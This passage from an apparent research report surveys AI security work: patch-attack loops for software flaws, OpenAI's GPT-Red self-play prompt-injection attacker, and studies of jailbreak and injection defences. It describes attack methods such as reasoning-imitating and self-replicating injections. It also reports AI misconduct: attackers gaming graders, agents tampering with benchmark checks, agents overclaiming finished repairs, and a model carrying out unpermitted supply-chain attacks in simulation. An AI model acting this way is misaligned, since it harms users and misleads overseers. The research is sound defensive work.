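The rules made winning easier for the attacker, who could read the patch before responding. The attacker also won if the patch didn't build or broke one of the program's normal functions. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five of these rounds in detail, so the number of wins that came from a successful attack is unknown.

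The original attack had stopped working in 524 periods of testing, but at least one other attack worked in 92 of them, or 18%. These periods weren't independent either, and some involved unfinished patches, but they show that blocking the known attack often isn't enough. The agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the main set of programs, agents said their repairs were complete in 12 cases, but nine of those repairs got less than full marks.

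Repairing a flaw is sometimes easier than attacking it. On 209 publicly known flaws, one agent using GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 175 repairs and 161 attacks, while another using the newer GPT-5.5 succeeded at 178 repairs and 201 attacks.

### Attacking a patch before accepting it

A lab can look for a way around a fix before relying on it. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) automates this for known software flaws. One agent builds a working attack and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and any attack that works becomes another test for the patch. The cycle repeats up to four times.

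In 41% of 101 runs, the attacker found a way past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Some of these bypasses may have been variations on the same attack, since the system didn't check how different they were. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore scored the final patches on attacks that neither agent had seen.

| Measure | One repair attempt | P2Patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out attacks blocked, of those the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
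| Held-out attacks blocked, of those the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Official fixes can miss attacks for years. A 2016 fix to Plexus-utils, a Java library, blocked the reported way of writing files outside the intended folder, but another way kept working for more than nine years.

P2Patch cost over four times as much, but the extra $1.64 per flaw is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. On the first measure, Iranmanesh and colleagues estimate that the lab would have to run it on about seven flaws to improve the result for one more, which works out at roughly $12 per improvement. Attacking the patch after it was written produced a statistically clear gain, but giving the patching agent a working attack at the start did not. This report counts attacking a patch as discovery, so the better repairs came from spending more on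 discovery after the first repair.

### Flaws found faster than organisations can fix them

Extra searching is less useful when people can't fix what it finds. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly update. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge has peaked.

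Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws found by Mythos, Anthropic's model for security work. Its chief executive put the third-quarter bill at "a couple hundred million dollars plus". Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, cautions that this figure includes work on preventing money laundering, and that the bank hasn't said how much of the total was due to Mythos.

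Anthropic's running count of the flaws it has reported in open-source software shows that the backlog is growing. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for May.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch | Without a known patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Maintainers seem to put serious flaws first. An article on longform.social says they had patched 75 of the 530 high-severity or critical flaws reported by Anthropic's May update, or 14%, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

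The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Timing is probably part of the explanation, since many of the reports were recent and Anthropic by convention waits 90 days before publishing an unpatched flaw. It now publishes details after that period.

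Patching in a hurry has risks too. Hendrix and Faler suggest that hasty patching contributed to outages in November at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Some organisations have kept up better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single version of Firefox, according to *Mythos Finds Vulnerabilities. But Can Anyone Patch Fast Enough?*, a blog post by the security company Eclypsium. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. AI labs are more like Mozilla when they repair their own models.

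## What did OpenAI gain from a full-scale training run devoted to finding attacks?

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded in far more test scenarios than human attackers had. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections. But GPT-5.6 did barely better than its predecessor on an outside benchmark, so the gain against attacks that GPT-Red didn't write is much less certain.

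### How the attacker and defenders train together

Labs often train models to resist a fixed collection of attacks, but a model can memorise these and still fall for new ones. OpenAI instead trained an attacker and several defenders against each other, a method called *self-play*. Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. OpenAI had already built a simpler automated attacker for its browser agent, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

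Each round of GPT-Red's training works like this:

1. The training system picks a task, such as answering a question by searching the web, and a defender to do it.
2. It picks one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a folder.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. Only its final version counts.
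4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

Rewarding the defender for finishing its task matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to ignore every web page.

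The validity checks stop the attacker from cheating. GPT-Red can't rewrite the search tool, because a criminal might control the text of one web page but not the tool. In jailbreak training rounds, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation. Some attackers still exploited the grading. In one case, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. A lab that treated every rewarded attack as a real failure would overcount its model's failures.

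OpenAI used many defenders because attackers trained against just one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. When it trained an attacker against nine models, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests the attacker was looking for each model's particular weaknesses. The defenders also have to keep learning, because attackers trained against defenders that didn't change became good mainly at beating those defenders.

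### What the run cost

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it into GPT-Red using roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. It calls this the largest documented safety training run. It hasn't published the GPU-hours, so outsiders can't work out the cost in dollars. Some of the compute went to ordinary training tasks, which OpenAI mixed in to keep the model honest and good at following instructions.

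The self-play run counts as joint compute, but its defenders don't appear to have become products. OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. This second stage is easier to divide because writing the attacks was discovery and training GPT-5.6 on them was repair, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the compute for either.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an absolute figure for a different automated search. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. That is equivalent to running 1,000 of these chips for 29 days. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the search would cost $1.4 million, though probably less in practice because a newer chip does the work of several A100s. It may have cost about as much as the human testing of GPT-5, roughly $900,000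 on the earlier assumptions.

### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using scenarios from a Gray Swan competition, in which participants tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI staff, describe the competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

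OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't. The competition supplied the scenario and the goal, whereas in real red teaming someone first has to notice that, say, a shared calendar is worth attacking.

The large training run also doesn't explain the whole difference between 13% and 84%. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, the model it had started from, in the same scenarios:

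| Attacker | Practice attempts on the target? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 without extra training | No | About the same as the human attackers |
| GPT-5.5 without extra training | Yes | Much better than the human attackers |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Best |

Any lab can let an existing model practise on the target, using extra compute only for the attempts. Practice works best when the attacker learns from each attempt. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its attack after every query succeeded more often than one that made the same number of unconnected attempts. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even with the same number of queries, so the training did help, but comparing GPT-Red only with people overstates the training's value.

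The training seems to have helped most with difficult targets. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. A lab could therefore use an ordinary model to find common failures and save the specially trained one for failures the ordinary model can't find.

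GPT-Red also successfully attacked a deployed AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

In September, GPT-Red found a kind of prompt injection that spreads between agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm and saw no effects outside the simulations. It plans to train future models not to pass such instructions on. Outside commentators also recommended limiting which agents can write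 to shared systems, which would slow the spread even if the training failed.

### Do better attackers make better training data?

The clearest evidence that training the attacker helps the defender comes from a smaller experiment. OpenAI trained a small GPT-5 model to resist direct prompt injections, using attacks from three sources: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could practise on the defender, and an attacker that kept training through self-play. The defender trained with self-play improved fastest and ended up the most resistant on held-out tests.

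OpenAI doesn't report how much total compute each method used. Training both the attacker and the defender takes more compute than leaving the attacker unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play produces the most resistance per GPU-hour.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-Red improved GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed many other things between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Earlier models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 therefore partly shows the effect of adding more of this training, rather than the effect of introducing it.

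### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that differed from its training data in several ways. The paper's text gives only the range of results for the second, third and fourth tests in this table.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Little: the same attacker and similar tasks | 99.95% |
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | The strong attacks, since it trained only on the weaker half | Just over 50% to 89% |
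| Held-out datasets | The tasks and scenarios, but not the general kind of work | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Coding agents | The whole field of work | Just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition scenarios | The scenarios, but not the attacker | More than 96% |
| Human attacks from the competition | The scenarios and the authors of the attacks | 100% |

An attack's strength matters as well as its unfamiliarity. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks, though it should have done worst on them if only unfamiliarity mattered. People wrote the competition attacks for older models and couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. GPT-Red could, and some of its attacks worked.

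OpenAI deliberately made the second test hard by measuring how often each attack worked on a defender, training GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and testing it on the rest. If, for example, 1% of the weaker attacks and 30% of the stronger ones worked on a model, it would resist 84.5% of a random mixture but only 70% of the stronger half. A result of 50% to 89% on the selected attacks is therefore compatible with a much higher figure on ordinary ones.

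GPT-5.6 also resists direct injections better than indirect ones. In August OpenAI updated the system card with results for all three GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, on average, 3.77% of indirect attacks worked on Sol, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones. One likely reason is that direct attacks break the simple rule that a user can't override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, such as one hidden in an email, the agent has to use some of the text and ignore the rest, and the injection can look like a normal part of the message.

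These are averages per attempt, so an attacker who made ten independent indirect attempts on Sol would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI ran the tests without the extra safeguards that protect its products, and it notes that ambiguous cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of them.

The most impressive result is for a kind of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Other researchers discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time, so criminals would probably have found it eventually too. OpenAI says the training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for either claim.

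### Little improvement against jailbreaks

GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, attacks hidden in images and attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation about as well as GPT-5.5 did. The updated models released in August did no better on this test than their recent predecessors, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI was still revising the test and treats the results as a rough guide, but they suggest that training against injections does little to prevent jailbreaks, even though both involve persuading a model to do something it shouldn't.

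The separate 700,000 GPU-hour search didn't remove the problem, since the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks before the launch. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* adds that these jailbreaks lasted through long tasks and didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. This is more worrying than the result from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that disguising requests to get past Anthropic's classifiers lowered science scores.

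### What outside tests found

OpenAI ran all the tests described so far on its own models, mostly with attacks from its own attacker. In July, Anthropic published an outside comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The comparison used a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, different from those in OpenAI's tests, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models.

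| Model | Indirect attacks that worked in OpenAI's tests | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts in Anthropic's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

The two tests gave similar success rates for a single attack on Sol, 3.77% in OpenAI's and 3.1% in Anthropic's. But Anthropic found almost no difference between Sol and GPT-5.5. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in opposite orders, with Luna the most resistant in OpenAI's test and by far the least resistant in Anthropic's.

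One explanation is that the GPT-5.6 models partly learned to recognise GPT-Red's style of attack, and that the smaller ones relied on this more. Sol's perfect result against the human attacks from the earlier competition is evidence against this, at least for Sol. The tests also differed in their scenarios and in how attacks were chosen, which alone could change the order.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and helped develop the benchmark, so its comparison isn't neutral. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. That difference would, if anything, have made OpenAI's models look better. The result suggests that moving up to the full-scale run added little protection against these attacks. It doesn't show that the whole approach failed, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

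In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) concludes more broadly from the same comparison that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, though he thinks preventing it in general is impossible.

### The next model

OpenAI scaled the method up again for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% and resistance to direct ones reached 99.99%. Out of a million indirect attacks like those in the test, about 2,100 would succeed, down from 37,700. These results still come from GPT-Red's own automated tests, though OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on an outside evaluation.

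Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6, including in the long conversations where GPT-5.6 had made no progress. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that were quite different from the ones used in training. This is better evidence of general resistance than the GPT-5.6 results, but OpenAI had added new training techniques by then, so GPT-Red's method may explain only part of the improvement.

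This kind of training also requires an attacker to train against. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission, tampering with software that other systems depend on, even though nobody had planted an instruction to do so. A model could therefore fail in this way even if it ignored every injected instruction.

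### Could other repairs have achieved as much?

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of GPT-Red with other repairs that use the same amount of compute. Anthropic's system card gives some idea of what the alternatives can do. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It then added auto mode, which combines probes that look for injections in what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

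| Model, with extended reasoning | Attacks that worked without safeguards | Attacks that worked with auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

Auto mode protected the older model almost as well as the newer one, although the older model was over eight times as vulnerable without it. For a lab worried mainly about browser agents, adding such safeguards might achieve more than retraining the model. Attackers who studied both the model and the safeguards would probably do better than these results suggest, and the card doesn't report how much compute the safeguards use.

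Which repair uses less compute would depend on the size of that ongoing overhead. The lab in the earlier example uses 10 million GPU-hours a month to serve customers. For that lab, a training run of 5 million GPU-hours (an illustrative figure) would use as much compute as a 1% overhead over 50 months, or a 20% overhead over two and a half months. The lab could also reuse the attacker to test later models, which would spread the run's compute across them, although OpenAI has so far kept training stronger attackers for each new generation.

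Neither repair makes it safe to give an agent unlimited access. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in July that labs' training seems to have made these attacks much harder. He described a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. He still advises against using such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

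## Do fixes for known jailbreaks hold against new ones?

A fix for a known jailbreak usually stops rewordings of the same attack and often stops stronger versions of it. Protection against new kinds of attack ranges from almost complete to almost none. Researchers who design an attack for a specific defence have usually broken that defence. Studies often seem to disagree about whether fixes generalise because they tested different kinds of attack.

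### Four distances

Suppose a lab retrains a chatbot to stop writing scam messages when users ask for them as scenes in a play. The next attack may be similar to this one or very different.

| Distance from the known attack | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A rewording | A user asks for the scam message as a scene in a film |
| A stronger attack of the same family | A program tries thousands of fictional settings and keeps the most effective one |
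| A new family | A user drops the fiction and hides the request in a code |
| An adaptive attacker | Someone works out how the fix recognises scam requests and designs an attack to avoid it |

An adaptive attacker chooses among rewordings, stronger attacks and new families of attack after the lab has chosen its fix, whereas in most tests researchers choose the attacks beforehand. A fix that works against one set of attacks also won't necessarily work against attacks less like the ones it was built to stop. For example, GPT-5.6 resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but just over half of the attacks in OpenAI's hardest held-out test.

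### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing it once

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a lab could block a new jailbreak after seeing a single example. The defender was given one successful attack from each of six families of jailbreak. A language model then made about 1,000 attempts to imitate each one, spread across different forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts, and placed it in front of GPT-4o and two smaller models.

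The filter cut the success rate of fresh attacks from the same families by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%. If half of all attacks had worked before, about one in 500 fresh attacks and one in 30 variants would still work. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, an average of about 12% of attacks got past the filter across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set. If each imitation is 1,000 tokens long, the 70-billion-parameter model could write 6,000 of them in about 35 minutes on one of the chips assumed earlier, for just over a dollar. The real cost would be higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, but still tiny. A lab that has confirmed one example of a jailbreak therefore gains little by paying testers to find more of the same kind.

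One alternative to the trained filter used a language model to write text patterns that matched known jailbreaks. It performed similarly to the filter on fresh attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants, so a lab that tested only fresh attacks might have chosen the wrong fix.

Some variants were rewordings, such as the same trick with a different code, while others were stronger attacks that combined two techniques. The defender had seen an example from each of the six families, so no variant came from a new one. Peng and colleagues also prepared the test attacks in advance, so nobody tried to get around the finished filter. They acknowledge that attackers who learned of the method might design attacks against it. The method also depends on the lab noticing a jailbreak before anyone does serious harm with it, so it is unsuitable as the only protection where a single answer could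 be catastrophic.

### How much more compute does an attacker need?

An attacker can often make an attack stronger by running it for longer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how attackers' compute trades off against defenders'. They trained models with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They then used gradient search to look for a short string that would make a model misclassify the text when added to the end of it.

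In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the model 200 times and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The protection also held against a stronger version of the same attack.

They then compared how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time with how much the defender had used for training. The relationship was roughly

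attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^s

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a lab that increased its adversarial training a hundredfold would force the attacker to use only ten times as much compute. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger, because the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and part of the increase arises because larger models take more compute to run, as in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

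The exponent also doesn't show which side uses more compute. Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task that used a millionth of the model's pre-training compute per message worked about half the time. After training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time. The defender therefore used as much compute once as an attacker would use on ten messages. This kind of training benefits a lab if attackers have to search again for every request. A universal jailbreak removes the benefit because the attacker also has to search only once.

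Howe and colleagues found that even small changes to an attack could defeat the fix. They trained models to resist attack strings placed at the end of the text. The larger models kept most of their protection when the string was moved to a point 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably protected when it was moved to the beginning, even though the method used to search for the strings was the same.

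The strength of the attack used in training mattered too. Models trained against gradient search also resisted a weaker search method they hadn't seen, but training on random strings gave little protection against gradient search. On small models, it lowered the attack's success rate only from above 95% to just below 75%, and larger models gained even less. These experiments used mostly classifiers and no human attackers, so the exact trade-off may not apply to chatbots.

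### Training an attacker alongside the defender

GPT-Red's training is the largest known example of co-training, in which attackers and defenders learn against each other. Smaller studies give more detail on how well those defenders resist attacks from outside the training.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model as both attacker and defender. For comparison, they trained another copy only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. Both copies started without safety training and were also trained on ordinary conversation. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are collections of disguised harmful requests, while DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

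| Measure | Official Llama model | Trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardTest attacks that worked | 22.3% | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that worked | 67.5% | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| DAN attacks that worked | 53.3% | 45.2% | 39.6% |
| Harmless prompts answered, of those that look harmful | 98.4% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

In Liu and colleagues' tests on WildJailbreak, co-training reduced the share of successful attacks by 44% compared with training against fixed attacks, when both models had also been trained on conversation. Their headline figure of 65.5% compares a co-trained model that had conversation training with a fixed-attack model that didn't. Some of the 44% reduction may come from refusing more often, since the co-trained model refused nearly twice as many of the harmless prompts.

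The training requests came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak test, so that test resembled the training data. On the DAN jailbreaks, co-training reduced the share of successful attacks by only 12% compared with training on fixed attacks. The copy trained on fixed attacks almost never gave harmful answers to those attacks, but that result was misleading because it did worse than the co-trained copy on all three tests.

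Two later studies, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained the attacker and the defender as separate models. Both used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues got their best results with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that worked before and after co-training, as each team measured it.

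| Test | Paulus and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 31.6% to 4.7% | 18.8% to 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% to 1.2% | 23.7% to 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% to 8.5% | 85.9% to 21.2% |
| DAN | 36.3% to 10.3% | 39.3% to 24.0% |

The starting figures differ even though both teams started from the same model, probably because they used different judges to decide whether an answer was harmful. Comparing final scores across the two studies is therefore unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues make such a comparison when they report that their defender answered about 94% of the harmless questions in another test, compared with 81% for the rival method. The 81% comes from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 82% on the same test before training the model, so their training hardly increased refusals of harmless questions.

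In both studies, DAN jailbreaks had a higher success rate after training than attacks from any other test. When Paulus and colleagues repeated their method on a Llama model, the success rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacks used to train their defender model were too similar. Their attacker model settled on a narrow set of ways to frame requests as training went on, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

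Using a stronger attacker may help. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%, though the rate for DAN attacks barely changed. The defender also refused more harmless prompts, which may explain part of the gain.

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the attacker needed to keep learning. When they froze it, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6% instead of 8.5%. Changing the judge had a larger effect. When it scored answers one at a time, rather than picking the better of two, the attack success rate rose to 30.8%. A lab should therefore check its judge before paying for a better attacker. Each run used at most 768 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, so such comparisons are affordable on small models.

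Paulus and colleagues also ran existing attack programs directly on the trained Qwen model. The success rates of two programs that rewrite requests in ordinary language fell from 45.0% and 48.8% before training to 7.2% and 10.0% afterwards. The success rate of gradient search, which produces strings that people can't read, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training had used readable attacks, so the protection was again weaker against attacks that were less like those used in training.

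### Holding out a whole family

Some studies test protection against new families of attack by leaving one family out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this with a detector for attempts to steal a chatbot's system prompt. The detector trained on three families at a time and caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth. It raised no false alarms, but each test included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, several times the rate for Anthropic's latest classifiers.

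This case is unusually easy because every attacker wants the same thing, the system prompt. The detector may have learned to recognise attempts to get it, whatever their wording.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. The method strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how it draws on earlier text. After training on harmful requests without jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks. When the training data also included two families of jailbreak, it rejected 96.6%. In both cases, it wrongly refused about 10% of prompts on a test of over-refusal. Training on known jailbreaks therefore made almost no difference, though a lab would still need them for testing. Neither result shows what would happen if an attacker studied the defence.

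### When the attacker knows the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. For each one, the team chose and tuned whichever method seemed most likely to work, including automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

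| Type of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, over 80% on a different measure for the other |

One defence trained on known prompt injections let through 2% of the attacks in a public benchmark but 96% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that let through almost no attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. A benchmark with fixed attacks can show that a defence is bad, but a good score may mean only that the defence recognises those attacks.

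On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A typical participant didn't necessarily beat the search, because many people worked on the same scenario.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute and didn't measure how much each successful attack cost. Their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. They acknowledge that a filter that fails against a well-funded expert can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The missing costs matter to a lab deciding how much to spend, because a fix that raises the cost of an attack from $10 to $10,000 is useful even if a determined attacker always succeeds.

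The success rate also depends on which adaptive attacker a study uses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences against fixed attacks and then against attackers that revise their injections after each failure. On one small Qwen model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Three of the defences failed at most 50% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken the same three 71% to 96% of the time. The models and tests differed, but the gap suggests that a weak adaptive attacker can make a defence look much safer than it is. The paper also attributes the brittleness of adversarial training partly to training examples that cover too few attack strategies.

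Some fixes hold against new attacks because they don't depend on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The code could do this because the secrets were known in advance, whereas no simple program could recognise every possible description of how to make a poison.

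### Old adaptive attacks become known attacks

Newer models resist many attacks that once worked. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The only adaptive attacker they could find with public code rarely succeeded, even against older models.

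Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents search for injections in parallel, share notes, and build on one another's best attempts. It could reliably trick models that had done well on public benchmarks. Giving the attacker a more capable underlying model made every target significantly less resistant, much as Panfilov and colleagues had found with jailbreaks.

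Kurakin and colleagues' test is strict in that the injected instruction asks for a random, harmless action, such as recording someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. To resist, a model has to recognise that the instruction has no authority, because there is no danger in the action for it to notice. Some models that fail this test might still refuse to steal data. The researchers also switched off Gemini's external safeguards, so the results don't show how often the attacks would work on Google's products.

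A lab can train its next model on the injections that such a system finds, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Those attacks are then known, but a more capable attacker may find others. Labs therefore need to update these fixes as attackers improve, much as they need to repeat the training for each new model.

### Can a weak attacker prepare a defence for a strong one?

A lab can't test its defences against next year's models. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that testing against a weaker attacker can be enough if that attacker has better information. They worked on the programs that automatically mark AI agents' work in benchmarks. Agents sometimes pass these checks without doing the task, for example by tampering with the clock that measures how fast their code runs. Zhong and colleagues found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968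 tasks across five benchmarks.

Their method repeats three steps:

1. One agent, the hacker, tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. Another agent, the fixer, changes the check to block whatever worked.
3. A legitimate solution runs against the new check. If it fails, the change is rejected.

In the strongest version, the hacker can read the check's source code, and fixes for one task can be used on others. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash model played both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the resulting checks against attacks from two more capable models on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips.

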